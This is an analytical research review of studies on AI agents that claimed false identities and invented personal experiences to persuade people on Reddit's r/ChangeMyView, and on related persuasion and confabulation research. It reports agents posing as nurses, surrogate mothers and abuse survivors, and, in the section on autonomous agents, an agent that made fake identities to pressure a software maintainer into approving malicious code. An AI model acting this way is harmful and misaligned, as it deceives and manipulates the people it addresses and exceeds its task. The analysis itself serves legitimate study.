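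The models in that study date from 2023, but newer tests suggest that the weakness remains. The model that gave one answer 200 times is a severe case of flattening, and shows that a model may encode how opinion divides without reproducing that division when it answers as one person at a time. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow method of simulating survey respondents with GPT 5.4, a much later OpenAI model. The quick method did at least as well, but both "diverge meaningfully" from the human samples. Researchers' choices may matter too. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varies the model, its settings, the amount of demographic detail and the way of sampling answers, and reexamines one of Argyle and colleagues' studies to see whether its conclusions depend on these choices.

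Readers may also fail to recognize which group a model is imitating. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write political messages in the language of Democrats or Republicans for an experiment with 4,955 Americans. Participants identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or reduced each party to a single typical opinion. The messages also adopted a party's language and beliefs without overt party cues, which could explain some of the errors.

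A model posing as a nurse on a forum could still convince readers even if it gets the range of nurses' opinions wrong, because it needs to portray only one believable member, not the whole group as a survey does. A portrayal that matches what outsiders imagine may even work well on outsiders, who make up most of the audience for any small group. Real members are better able to notice mistakes.

### Small models and eight political personas

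Olejnik tested whether a model can stay in character across many arguments. The experiment used 180 archived threads from r/ChangeMyView, eight personas ranging from far left to far right, and four models small enough to run on consumer hardware. One of the models, Gemini Nano, is built into Google's Chrome browser. Each model replied to the original post in one condition and to the comment that had changed the poster's mind in the other. This produced 11,520 replies, none of which appeared on the forum.

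An LLM judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance, and fidelity was the average of the three scores. Median fidelity was between 4.1 and 4.3. The choice of persona affected fidelity more than the choice of model. When the judge could also see the thread, scores rose for the moderate, empathetic persona and fell for the sarcastic right-wing persona and the condescending moderate persona.

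Having an opponent made the personas more extreme. When far-left and far-right personas answered the post, 42% to 64% of their replies were both forceful and openly ideological, depending on the model. That share rose to 69% to 85% when they answered the winning comment.

No human checked the scores, and the judge, Qwen3-30B, was also one of the four models tested. Its scores showed no obvious bias toward its own replies, which received the lowest average fidelity. But the scores show only that an LLM can recognize the personas. People might not, since readers in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had difficulty recognizing GPT-4's partisans.

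The personas also consisted of political views and writing styles, with no careers or traumas to keep consistent. Every reply started from the same written description, so the models did not need a record of what they had written in other threads. Olejnik lists a memory for biographical details among the components that a working influence operation would need. Without one, a model that invents a new past for each comment could claim to be a nurse in one thread and a retired firefighter in the next, and anyone who opened the account's profile could see both claims.

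## How often the Reddit agents claimed or targeted an identity

Jaidka and Ahmed report that the covert agents on r/ChangeMyView claimed an identity of their own in 42.9% of the comments that the moderators released. They report identity targeting in 46.1%, but that figure is probably too high because it includes comments that discuss a group the reader may not belong to.

Nobody else appears to have coded the archive systematically, though journalists read it and picked out examples. The Decoder reported that the accounts "frequently" invented identities but gave no count. One account claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother and argued against a ban on paid surrogacy, and others posed as doctors, lawyers or veterans. The Decoder also suggested that the invented identities were part of the Personalization arm, but this can't be confirmed from the archive.

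### The coding scheme

Jaidka and Ahmed used content analysis, in which researchers define a set of categories and a coder decides which of them apply to each text. The 1,532 comments come from 1,515 threads, so the agents almost always left only one comment per thread. Half of the comments are between 200 and 256 words long. The dataset covers five subreddits (Reddit's forums), although Jaidka and Ahmed describe the experiment only as one on r/ChangeMyView.

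For identity targeting, the coder looked for references to the reader's race, gender, religion, nationality, political affiliation, age, trauma history, socioeconomic background or professional role. It also recorded whether each reference aligned the writer with the reader, challenged the reader's position, or reframed what the discussion treats as normal or fair. In a thread about nurses' strikes, "you've been on a picket line yourself" would align, "you've never worked a night shift" would challenge, and "you're judging this as a patient, so try judging it as an employee" would reframe.

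Identity adoption could be demographic (such as race or nationality), professional (lawyer, medical worker) or experiential (survivor, immigrant, veteran). The coder again recorded a function, this time from four options:

- credibility, where the identity makes the writer seem competent
- experiential authority, where the writer has lived through the thing under discussion
- moral positioning, where the identity supports a moral stance
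- adversarial contrast, where the writer sets their own identity against someone else's

The coder was a language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Jaidka and Ahmed ran it at temperature 0, the least random setting, so that repeated runs would give nearly the same labels. Llama received one comment at a time, apparently without the post that the comment answered. Jaidka and Ahmed instructed it to copy the exact words behind each label and not to infer identities that the comment neither stated nor clearly implied. An older, larger Llama model wrote some of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed don't examine whether a model from the same family labels such comments differently from a human coder.

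### The counts

A comment can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of either kind | 1,030 | 67.2% |
| Identity targeting | 707 | 46.1% |
| Identity adoption | 657 | 42.9% |
| Negative alignment | 1,429 | 93.3% |
| Positive alignment | 1,112 | 72.6% |
| External authority (outside sources) | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Experiential authority (personal experience) | 991 | 64.7% |
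| Social expectations (common beliefs or norms) | 238 | 15.5% |
| Institutional authority (an organization or government) | 99 | 6.5% |
| Credentials | 59 | 3.9% |
| Forum rules | 2 | 0.1% |

Jaidka and Ahmed give no breakdown of the identity labels, although Llama was instructed to record whether each of the 657 comments claimed a job, a race or a trauma, and whether it used an identity to align with readers or to challenge them. They write that the agents placed themselves within the reader's "identity frame" by aligning, challenging or reframing, but they don't report how often the agents did each.

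The archive also lacks about 250 of the comments that The Decoder counted. If none of these claimed an identity, the share of comments that did would fall to 37%, and if all of them did, it would rise to 51%.

### Whether the agents combined the two moves

The table doesn't list comments with both identity adoption and identity targeting, but their number follows from the other three. Adding 707 and 657 counts every comment with both labels twice, while the 1,030 comments with either label include it once. The overlap is therefore

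707 + 657 − 1,030 = 334 comments, or 21.8% of the total.

If the agents had used the two moves independently, about 303 comments (707 × 657 / 1,532) would have contained both by chance. The actual overlap is only 31 comments larger.

| | Adoption | No adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Targeting** | 334 | 373 | 707 |
| **No targeting** | 323 | 502 | 825 |
| **Total** | 657 | 875 | 1,532 |

The agents claimed an identity in 47% of the comments with targeting and 39% of those without. The correlation between the two labels is about 0.08, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always occur together. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance among 1,532 unrelated comments, but it is small. The topics of the posts could explain it even if the agents didn't pair the two deliberately, since a post about race gives a commenter more reason both to mention a race and to claim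 one.

Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that the patterns they found "co-occur systematically" and form a "rhetorical architecture". The counts for the two identity moves offer little support for this. Most comments with identity content use only one move, and about a third of all comments use neither.

### Agreement, disagreement and authority

The remaining labels in the table come from a scheme that Emily Bender and colleagues published in 2011 for studying arguments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. In this scheme, "alignment" means how writers express agreement or disagreement with what someone else has said, not the alignment of AI systems with human values. Positive alignment includes concessions and partial agreement, as in "you're right that patients suffer when a ward closes". Negative alignment includes disagreeing, correcting a mistake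 or rejecting a premise, as in "but a ban wouldn't keep nurses in their jobs".

At least 1,009 of the 1,532 comments (66%) must both concede something and dispute something else, because the counts for the two labels add up to far more than 1,532. The counts don't show which came first.

The forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, so an agent that followed this rule could hardly have avoided being labeled as negatively aligned. The 93.3% rate for negative alignment therefore doesn't show that the agents were aggressive.

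Alignment moves and authority claims were so common that they had to overlap often, so the very high rates of co-occurrence that Jaidka and Ahmed emphasize are unsurprising. Negative alignment and external authority must occur together in at least 68% of the comments, and would do so in 70% if they were unrelated.

An authority claim gives readers a reason to believe the writer. The most common kind, external authority, means citing a law, research or another outside source. Llama recorded whether a comment cited a source, not whether the source existed or supported the point. Claims based on credentials, meaning formal training or expertise, appear in 59 comments. Even if all 59 also claimed an identity, they would make up only 9% of the comments with identity adoption. The agents may have claimed jobs more often than that, since "I work in tech" is a professional identity but not a credential.

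Experiential authority appears in 991 comments and identity adoption in 657. The gap is surprising, because the instructions define experiential authority as "first-person lived experience" and the definition of identity adoption also includes experiential identities. Adoption and targeting appear together in 334 comments.

Part of the gap may be real, since people can draw on experience without claiming to belong to any group. *ARGUS* (2026), an analysis of storytelling on r/ChangeMyView, reproduces a thread in which a poster calls "be yourself" useless advice. A commenter replies that they had to hear it from several people before it "clicked" and they relaxed on dates. This reply changed the poster's mind. The commenter relies on experience but claims no identity beyond that of someone who has been on dates.

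Any first-person experience that a language model reports is synthetic lived experience, whether or not the comment names a group. If Llama applied the experiential label correctly, almost two-thirds of the comments contained some, so 42.9% understates how often the agents invented personal experiences.

Llama may not always have applied the label correctly. Jaidka and Ahmed print the openings of two comments that received it, and neither excerpt contains the word "I". One defends school detention as a necessary tool, and the other contrasts a 25-year-old who lacks life skills with a 10-year-old who has them. But both excerpts stop after about 200 characters, and the median comment has 1,443, so the personal experience may come later.

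At least 605 comments, or 39%, must include both an outside source and personal experience. This overlap makes it hard to tell from the comments alone, without controlled experiments, whether identity or information persuaded readers.

### Cues for mental shortcuts

Jaidka and Ahmed also used Llama to check the comments for eight kinds of biased or hasty reasoning, drawn mainly from Kahneman's work. The most common was the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which appeared in 43.8% of the comments. The representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar type, appeared in 40.5%, and attribute substitution, answering an easier question in place of a hard one, appeared in 40.4%.

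An agent can invent the examples that such reasoning depends on. One agent wrote that it worked in tech and then argued, "I've met construction workers who can break down complex social issues". Llama labelled the passage as availability, because the writer uses a few vivid acquaintances to support a general claim, and also as representativeness. The agent had made up these acquaintances, so its claim had even less support than a human's generalization from a few real ones.

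In their abstract and conclusion, Jaidka and Ahmed list confirmation bias first among the cues they consider especially prevalent. In their results, it ranks fifth of eight at 24.4%, between overconfidence in a coherent story (27.2%) and generalizing from a small sample (20.4%). They also write that such cues appear in the large majority of comments. None of these cues appears in half of the comments, so the claim can hold only for several combined, and they give no combined figure.

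The labels describe the reasoning in the comments, not its effect on readers. Llama was instructed to label a comment as confirmation bias when the comment suppressed or dismissed evidence against its own position. That label doesn't show that the comment appealed to the reader's existing beliefs, and it may well have challenged them, since replies on the forum must oppose the poster.

### How reliable the identity labels are

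Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity labels by reviewing 50 comments that Llama had marked as containing identity content and 50 that it had not. They found no systematic errors, but they don't report how many other errors there were, whether two people judged the comments separately, or how often the two agreed.

Moderate random errors would change the totals little, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out when a label applies to almost half of the texts. If Llama missed 10% of the comments with an identity claim and wrongly marked 10% of those without one, the true rate of identity adoption would be (0.429 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 41%, compared with the measured 42.9%.

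A loose definition does more harm, because its errors all go in the same direction. Jaidka and Ahmed print four comments that were labeled as identity targeting. In one, Llama marked "Eastern religions" and "Abrahamic faiths". In another, about whether mocking tourists harms the alliance between the United States and Europe, it marked "American tourists", "Europeans" and "Americans". A third is the comment about teenagers and psychiatric diagnoses. These three comments discuss groups that the poster need not belong to. Only the fourth has "you" among its marked phrases.

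A coder that reads the comment without the post can't know whether the reader is an American or a teenager. The check on 100 comments would not have caught the problem, since Jaidka and Ahmed present these examples as correct. Four examples can't establish how often this happened, but users of r/ChangeMyView often argue about religion, gender and politics, so a coder that marks any group under discussion will partly be measuring the topics of the posts. Identity adoption is less prone to this error because it requires a first-person claim. The combined figure of 67.2% includes the targeting labels, so it has the same weakness.

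The paper's high agreement statistics apply to the labels for mental shortcuts, not to identity. They are values of Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.835 between the two human annotators, and 0.895 and 0.920 between Llama and each of them.

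Even these values are probably somewhat high. The annotators judged whether Llama's labels were correct instead of labeling the texts themselves, which makes it easier to agree with the model. Jaidka and Ahmed also rewrote the instructions in response to the annotators' objections to Llama's first attempt, then tested it on the same 400 cases. They acknowledge that the resulting accuracy is an upper bound.

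Jaidka and Ahmed did not run a new check of the alignment and authority labels. They relied on an earlier validation of the same scheme in Churina and Jaidka's *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024), which reports very high agreement between model and human annotators. But its printed instructions give annotators only four options for authority: forum, external, social expectations and none. An annotator following them could not have chosen "experiential", the label Jaidka and Ahmed found in 64.7% of the comments, so the validation does not clearly support that label.

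The counts also don't show whether any claim made a comment more successful, because Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments and did not compare those that earned a delta with those that didn't. They mention public reports of 6 to 12 deltas per account. This can't be true of all 33 accounts, because they would then have earned at least 198 deltas, and The Decoder reports a total of 137.

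### Whether people on the forum write differently

Human members of r/ChangeMyView also tell others who they are. Churina and Jaidka quote one who explained that "my opinion was a reflection of my experience as a Black American". Nobody has used Jaidka and Ahmed's identity categories to measure how often human members do this, so we don't know whether the agents' rate of 42.9% is unusually high.

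Jaidka and Ahmed do compare authority and alignment. They conclude that the agents "inverted" the human pattern on every dimension, claiming authority more, disagreeing more, and relying more on outside sources than on experience. The human side of the comparison comes from two earlier papers that Jaidka co-authored.

Churina and Jaidka fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on political arguments from Twitter and r/ChangeMyView, and coded the results. Of the 89 texts they label the Reddit baseline, they report that 67 (75%) made no authority claim, 19 (21%) claimed experiential authority, two (2%) cited an external source and one appealed to social expectations. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the covert agents used personal experience three times as often as people do, and outside sources more than thirty times as often.

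It is hard to know how far to rely on these 89 texts. Churina and Jaidka use "baseline" sometimes for human writing and sometimes for a model without fine-tuning, and they don't define it for this table. The table also conflicts with the paper's text, which reports 11 external references for the model fine-tuned on Reddit, while the table lists two.

The same paper's results on disagreement weigh against Jaidka and Ahmed's conclusion. Churina and Jaidka scored the strength of alignment from 0 to 12. The Reddit baseline averaged 7.86 for negative alignment, near the top of the range they call moderate, and 2.08 for positive alignment, which they call weak. An average strength isn't a share of comments, so it can't be compared directly with the agents' 93.3%. But if humans wrote these texts, people on the forum disagree with each other a great deal, as you would expect from its rules.

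Jaidka and Ahmed's statement that people agree and disagree in roughly equal proportions comes from *Auditing Counterfire*. For that paper, Verma, Jaidka and Churina (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models write 32,000 counter-arguments to posts from r/ChangeMyView, and compared them with human ones. To detect alignment and authority, they searched the Reddit arguments for phrases that annotators had marked in Wikipedia discussions. The human arguments scored 12 each for positive and negative alignment, 10 each for experiential, external and forum authority, and 8 for social expectations.

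These numbers seem to count how many phrases from the Wikipedia list appeared, and they are certainly not percentages of comments. A phrase used once might count the same as one used in every comment, so two scores of 12 don't show how many people agreed or disagreed. Wikipedia editors often argue by citing the site's rules, so their vocabulary may also be a poor fit for a debate about vaccination or gun control.

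The human arguments in that study are also unusual, because Verma and colleagues drew them from a collection of political threads in which each counter-argument had changed the poster's mind. Successful political arguments may contain more evidence, or more personal stories, than the average comment.

Verma and colleagues show that a language model doesn't necessarily write as the covert agents did. When they gave GPT-3.5 Turbo outside evidence and asked only for a convincing argument, it scored zero on every type of alignment and authority. When they told it to ask the reader questions, its score for experiential authority rose to 6. The published version, *"Reasoning" with Rhetoric* (2025), adds newer models, including GPT-4o, and still finds that GPT-3.5 Turbo falls short of human rhetorical quality. The covert agents also had newer models, a judge choosing among 16 drafts and, in the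 planned prompt, permission to invent a persona. Any of these differences could have raised the number of authority claims.

*AI Argues Differently* (2025) compares human and model-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView more directly. It finds that the arguments of three language models are more explicitly respectful and more positive than those of people, and closer in style to the original post. This finding and Jaidka and Ahmed's can both be correct, because the label for negative alignment applies to any correction, however polite, so a courteous comment can contain a lot of it.

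When the agents are compared with people from other studies, any gap between them may partly reflect differences in topic, period and coding method. A post about sexual assault, for example, will draw more personal accounts from human users than a post about Costco's chicken. If the agents answered more posts of the first kind than the people in the baseline did, they would seem more inclined to claim personal experience even if they wrote exactly like the humans replying to the same posts.

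Comparing replies within the same threads removes most of these differences, and other researchers' datasets already allow it. *Webis ChangeMyView Corpus 2020 (Webis-CMV-20)* (2020) pairs a human comment that won a delta with one that did not, both replying to the same post. *I understand your perspective* (2026) compares three language models' answers to posts from the forum with human comments that had changed someone's opinion.

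To compare the covert agents with humans, a researcher would give Llama the human replies from the same 1,515 threads, along with the original posts, and apply the same instructions to both groups. This would produce the first human rate for identity adoption. It would make sense to code the winning human replies separately, because the agents' comments had also been selected. Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within the same threads a priority for future work.

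## How often models invent a personal history in other settings

The covert accounts on Reddit claimed an identity in 42.9% of their comments, but they were trying to win arguments with strangers. Models also invent a past when they aren't trying to persuade anyone, for instance while comforting a caregiver or chatting about childhood. In the one experiment that varied the conditions, the share of messages with an invented past ranged from almost zero to about 40%, depending on the user's message and the model's instructions.

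### Replies to dementia caregivers

Goel and colleagues collected posts and replies from two online communities for people affected by Alzheimer's disease and related dementias: the subreddit r/Alzheimers and ALZConnected, a forum hosted by the Alzheimer's Association. They then had three models answer the same posts in the role of a peer offering support. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model from Google. No caregiver received the models' replies.

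Goel and colleagues read 1,000 human replies, half from each community, and sorted the personal narratives in them into seven types.

| Type of narrative | Human replies | What the writer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Care navigation | 257 | Dealing with doctors, insurers or care homes |
| Grief and emotional survival | 193 | Mourning a relative who is still alive |
| Advice through experience | 182 | What they tried at home and whether it worked |
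| Shared experience | 160 | A similar situation with their own relative |
| Normalization and identity repair | 66 | Their own guilt or anger, to ease the reader's shame |
| Boundary-setting | 58 | Realizing that they could not provide care alone |
| Warning | 47 | A danger they had underestimated |

Because a reply could contain several types, the table doesn't show how many replies contained any narrative. The counts add up to 963, so at least 37 replies had none, and possibly many more.

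Goel and colleagues then read 637 of the models' replies: 196 from Llama, 217 from GPT-4o-mini and 224 from MedGemma. The models usually offered the same reassurance as human replies but left out the story behind it. One human reply warned of a mother who found another way to use the stove after her family turned it off. When GPT-4o-mini replied to a caregiver worried about scams, it praised her protective instincts but told no such story.

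Some replies, mostly from Llama, claimed personal experience. Llama wrote "I've been there too," for example, before suggesting ways to make mealtimes more engaging. GPT-4o-mini generally avoided such claims and wrote that many caregivers share these feelings, while MedGemma mostly reflected the caregiver's emotions back.

A subtler form was the phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which implies that the model has listened to caregivers over the years, without claiming that it has cared for anyone itself. Goel and colleagues call this "borrowed experiential authority".

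The paper doesn't report how many of the 637 replies claimed or implied experience. The nearest figures come from running LIWC, a program that counts words by category, on all the human and model replies. First-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the words in human replies, compared with 1.7% for Llama, 0.9% for MedGemma and 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Words about the past were also two to three times as common in the human replies as in the model replies.

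These rates poorly measure how often models invent experiences, because a phrase like "I'm sorry to hear this" contains a first-person word but claims no past. MedGemma used first-person words more than four times as often as GPT-4o-mini, yet Goel and colleagues judged it the least narrative of the three. The word counts do show that these models wrote far less about themselves than real peers do, even when told to sound like peers.

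### Conversations that invite a personal story

*Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) reports a rate for "self-confabulation", Chen's term for a model inventing its own past to deepen rapport with a user. The invented details included pets, a recent breakup, and a working-class childhood with a particular mother.

Chen's first attempt to measure how often models invent a personal history found almost no cases. It used conversations that encouraged the user to rely on the model, which gave the model little reason to talk about itself. Chen then switched to conversations in which a user describes a concrete experience and asks the model to respond in kind. Chen tested a reasoning model, which writes intermediate text, called a trace, before its reply, and checked both the trace and the reply for an invented past.

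| Condition | Share of turns with an invented past |
|---|---|
| User shares an experience and invites one back: trace | 39% |
| User shares an experience and invites one back: reply | 36% |
| Same kind of material, plain assistant prompt | 22% |
| Same kind of material, instruction not to claim a past | 1% |
| Material that encourages reliance on the model | About 0 |

The behaviour continued under a plain assistant prompt, so Chen concludes that the model was not merely obeying an instruction to play a role. Chen also tested a placebo, an added rule unrelated to the model's past. It did not remove the inventions, so the drop to 1% came from the content of the instruction rather than from adding a rule.

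The study is a single-author preprint. Chen doesn't name the model in this test or give the number of turns, so the rates are hard to judge. If the 1% is a simple share of turns and not a rounded zero, the test had at least 67 turns, because one case in 66 would round to 2%. With 67 independent turns, the 39% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The real margin could be wider, since a model that has invented a dog may mention it again later in the conversation.

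Chen also doesn't report how well human readers agreed on what counted as an invented past. The preprint's agreement figures are for a different measure, how far a reply presents the model as the user's only source of support. The drop from 39% to 1% is so large that it would probably remain even with many coding errors, but the difference between 39% and 22% is less certain.

Chen tested whether invented pasts are associated with greater dependence on the model, but 19 pairs of dialogues were too few to tell. The Bayes factor was about 1.1, which means the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect predicted the data almost equally well.

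A larger study, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), gives some independent support. It tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large for 14 human-like behaviours, including claims to a personal history. Another copy of Gemini played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each model, producing 4,800 messages per model. Three LLM judges labelled the messages, and a behaviour counted as present when at least two of them found it.

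Ibrahim and colleagues wrote the opening messages to draw out human-like answers. One asks what the model enjoyed most as a child. In another conversation, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the model deals with uncomfortable situations. The model answers that deep breaths have helped it and that it sometimes steps outside for a few minutes.

Of the 14 human-like behaviours, only validating the user's feelings and using first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of every model's messages. At least one of the four models therefore claimed a personal history in half of its messages or fewer, even though the prompts encouraged human-like answers. Human-like behaviour in general was most common in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For most of the behaviours, more than half of first appearances came in the second turn or later, so a test with one question and one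 answer would miss many of them.

Models seem to rarely invent experiences when they have a document to discuss and no user is telling them a story. *AI-generated podcasts* (2025) examines NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns uploaded documents into a spoken conversation between two artificial hosts. It reports only one case in which a host claimed to have experienced something. That episode was generated from an empty PDF, and the hosts had started discussing how the brain fills in missing information. One of them then began an anecdote with "I swear this happened", but the story was generic and made little sense in context.

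### Counter-arguments without a persona

The closest comparison with the Zurich experiment comes from models that argued on r/ChangeMyView topics without being given a persona. In *I understand your perspective*, Esra Dönmez and Agnieszka Falenska gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo social and political posts, followed by "You have one chance to change my view." The posts were written before 2016, so no human comment in the data could have come from an LLM. The researchers compared the models' answers with 7,254 human comments that had won deltas.

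Dönmez and Falenska used classifiers, programs trained to recognize a feature of a text, to detect nine "social dimensions" of language. Four of these most directly concern how a writer relates to the reader or supports a claim.

| Dimension | Definition | Models' odds compared with winning human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Willingness to rely on another's actions or judgment | Far higher, present in nearly all model replies |
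| Identity | Shared sense of belonging to the same group | 73% higher |
| Similarity | Shared interests, motivations or outlooks | 39% lower |
| Knowledge | Exchange of ideas or information | 47% lower |

The odds of a feature are p / (1 − p), where p is the share of texts that contain it. If 15% of the winning human comments expressed a shared group identity, odds 73% higher would mean that about 23% of the models' replies did. If 15% of the human comments expressed similarity, odds 39% lower would mean that about 10% of the models' replies did.

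Dönmez and Falenska illustrate the "identity" dimension with "They are members of their tribe", in which the writer claims nothing about themselves. The dimension therefore doesn't measure identity adoption, and the 73% doesn't show that models pose as group members more often than people do.

The result for trust is also easy to read too much into. The models often opened with "I understand your perspective", which the classifier counts as an expression of trust. The phrase flatters the reader a little but doesn't imply any personal history.

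Similarity is the closest of the nine dimensions to "I've been there too", although it can also mean a shared outlook. The models expressed less similarity than the winning commenters did. This is consistent with the caregiver study, in which models expressed plenty of understanding but wrote little about themselves.

Among the human comments, those that won deltas had 58% higher odds of expressing similarity and 84% higher odds of conveying knowledge than those that didn't. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), whose method Dönmez and Falenska reused, had also found that knowledge, similarity and trust mattered most in convincing arguments on the forum. It found that signalling group identity was less effective in reply to posts with a tone of conflict. These are correlations, and winning comments may differ from others in many ways.

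Readers judged the models' replies persuasive despite their relative lack of similarity and knowledge. Dönmez and Falenska showed crowdworkers 100 posts, each with a winning human comment and a reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 83% of cases, most of the workers who judged the pair thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view, though they were guessing what would persuade someone else. Their preference stayed much the same whether the human comment relied on trust or on knowledge.

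### Influence campaigns and autonomous agents

Jaidka and Ahmed write that influence campaigns have tried to use LLMs to generate comments and fake personas. They cite a 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts at "deceptive activity". This count can't be compared with the rates above because it doesn't measure what share of the campaigns' messages claimed a false identity.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Incident Report* that an agent had created fake online identities to press a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code. The agent was in a cybersecurity test with open internet access, and nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated repeats of the test, the model often concluded, without valid grounds, that the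 people it was targeting were simulated.

### Why the rates differ so much

The user's invitation has a large effect, at least in Chen's test. When someone describes a parent's death and asks about similar experiences, people typically answer with a story from their own life, so a model is likely to do the same. Dönmez and Falenska found a milder form of mirroring in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more likely than winning human commenters to answer expressions of support or similarity in kind. Some posts on r/ChangeMyView describe personal experiences, which may have prompted the Zurich agents to reply with invented ones.

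Instructions can raise or lower the rate. Chen nearly eliminated invented pasts with one instruction, while the Zurich researchers' planned prompt explicitly allowed the model to make up a persona. The caregiver study's prompts fall between these two, because they asked for a peer-like reply that a model could give with or without a false claim. Llama and GPT-4o-mini handled this differently under the same peer role, so the choice of model matters too.

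Whether a model is asked to argue or to comfort probably explains less than one might expect about how often it invents a personal history. Verma and colleagues detected no appeals to experience in the arguments GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote from plain prompts, so an instruction to argue is not enough to produce such claims. The task may still matter somewhat, because an invented job or trauma can serve as evidence in an argument, whereas a comforting reply can do without one.

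Selection may account for much of the 43% rate on Reddit, and the models may have claimed identities in a far smaller share of their drafts. Every Zurich comment had won a tournament in which a judge chose between competing drafts, whereas Goel and colleagues, Chen, and Dönmez and Falenska studied replies that had not been selected this way. If the drafts were independent and the judge chose a draft with an identity claim over one without it 70% of the time, a 15% rate among the drafts would be enough to produce about 43% among the winners. If the judge always preferred drafts with identity claims, 3.4% would be enough.

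The studies also count different things. Going by their definitions, they would probably classify these four sentences as follows:

| Sentence from a model | Identity adoption (Jaidka and Ahmed) | Invented past (Chen) | First-person singular word (Goel and colleagues) | Shared group identity (Dönmez and Falenska) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've looked after my mother for three years." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
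| "I lost my dog last spring." | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "I'm sorry you're going through this." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Nurses look after their own." | No | No | No | Yes |

Chen's measure includes any invented past, even one that doesn't make the model a member of a group. Its nearest equivalent in the Reddit data is therefore experiential authority, not identity adoption. Jaidka and Ahmed report experiential authority in almost two-thirds of the covert agents' comments, well above the 36% of replies in which Chen found an invented past, although Jaidka and Ahmed's label may be unreliable.

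The rates also depend on the unit counted. Jaidka and Ahmed counted whole comments, which have more room for a personal claim than a short chat message. Chen counted turns, and a conversation has many turns. At 22% per turn, a five-turn conversation would have a 71% chance of containing at least one invented past if the turns were independent (1 − 0.78⁵). If the inventions all fell in the same few conversations, the chance could be as low as 22%. A user who shares personal stories with a chatbot over several turns may therefore be much more likely to encounter an invented past than the rate per turn suggests.

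## Whether claiming an identity makes a text more persuasive

Research on human persuasion gives good reason to expect that the words "as a nurse" will strengthen an argument about hospitals, but the largest randomized experiments on AI persuasion did not test false first-person identities. Models given the instructions closest to claiming one changed people's opinions no more than models simply told to be persuasive, and models told to supply facts changed opinions more than either.

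### Why a claimed identity might help

Theories of persuasion have long included source credibility, the trust an audience places in whoever is speaking. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) lists it alongside the quality of the message and the audience's existing views. Readers also habitually judge whether a speaker is reliable, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. A stated profession may be enough to convince them that the speaker is reliable.

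Similarity could help too, because a reader may trust someone who seems to belong to the same group. But a comment that opens with "As a union organizer" in a thread about nurses' strikes might persuade some readers and put off others, so an average effect of zero could result from gains and losses that cancel out.

Claimed identities often come with a story, and the story itself may persuade readers. *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions* (Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2025) describes "narrative transportation", in which readers become so immersed in a story that they argue back less and identify with its characters. Researchers have documented this mostly in controlled experiments and in fields such as health and education.

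The closest finding about lived experience comes from *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin et al., 2021). Its 15 studies included online surveys, representative samples, behavioral research with community members, and analyses of social and traditional media. People said that facts and statistics were important for building mutual respect, but personal experiences earned more respect from opponents. Kubin and colleagues argue that this happens because an experience seems truer than a fact, which makes the person reporting it seem more rational.

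Personal experiences earned more respect than facts only when people disagreed about a moral question. When people agreed, or disagreed about something that wasn't a moral question, facts earned just as much respect. The most effective experiences were relevant to the issue and involved suffering or the risk of it. The history of abuse that one covert Reddit account invented for a thread about sexual violence against men had both features.

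Kubin and colleagues measured respect, though, and a reader can respect an opponent without being persuaded. Respect may make people more willing to listen, which could lead to persuasion later, but their result doesn't show that it does.

Some of these advantages may carry over to machines. Burtell and Woodside suggested in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that people might credit an AI with the qualities of the role it emulates. They also pointed out that AI systems don't have reputations to protect the way people do. If a covert agent is caught pretending to be a nurse, its operator can open another account, whereas a person caught doing the same may lose the trust of everyone who knows them.

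### The "Levers" experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* between December 2024 and May 2025. About 42,000 British adults took part, some more than once, for 76,977 participations in total. Each person rated a political position, such as reaching net zero emissions by 2050 even at higher cost, on three questions scored from 0 to 100. Most then talked with one of 19 LLMs that tried to move them toward the position, and afterwards rated the position again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 positions, and conversations in the persuasion groups averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

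The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant. Random assignment makes the groups of participants alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their final opinions shows the effect of what the researchers varied.

Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasiveness. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart.

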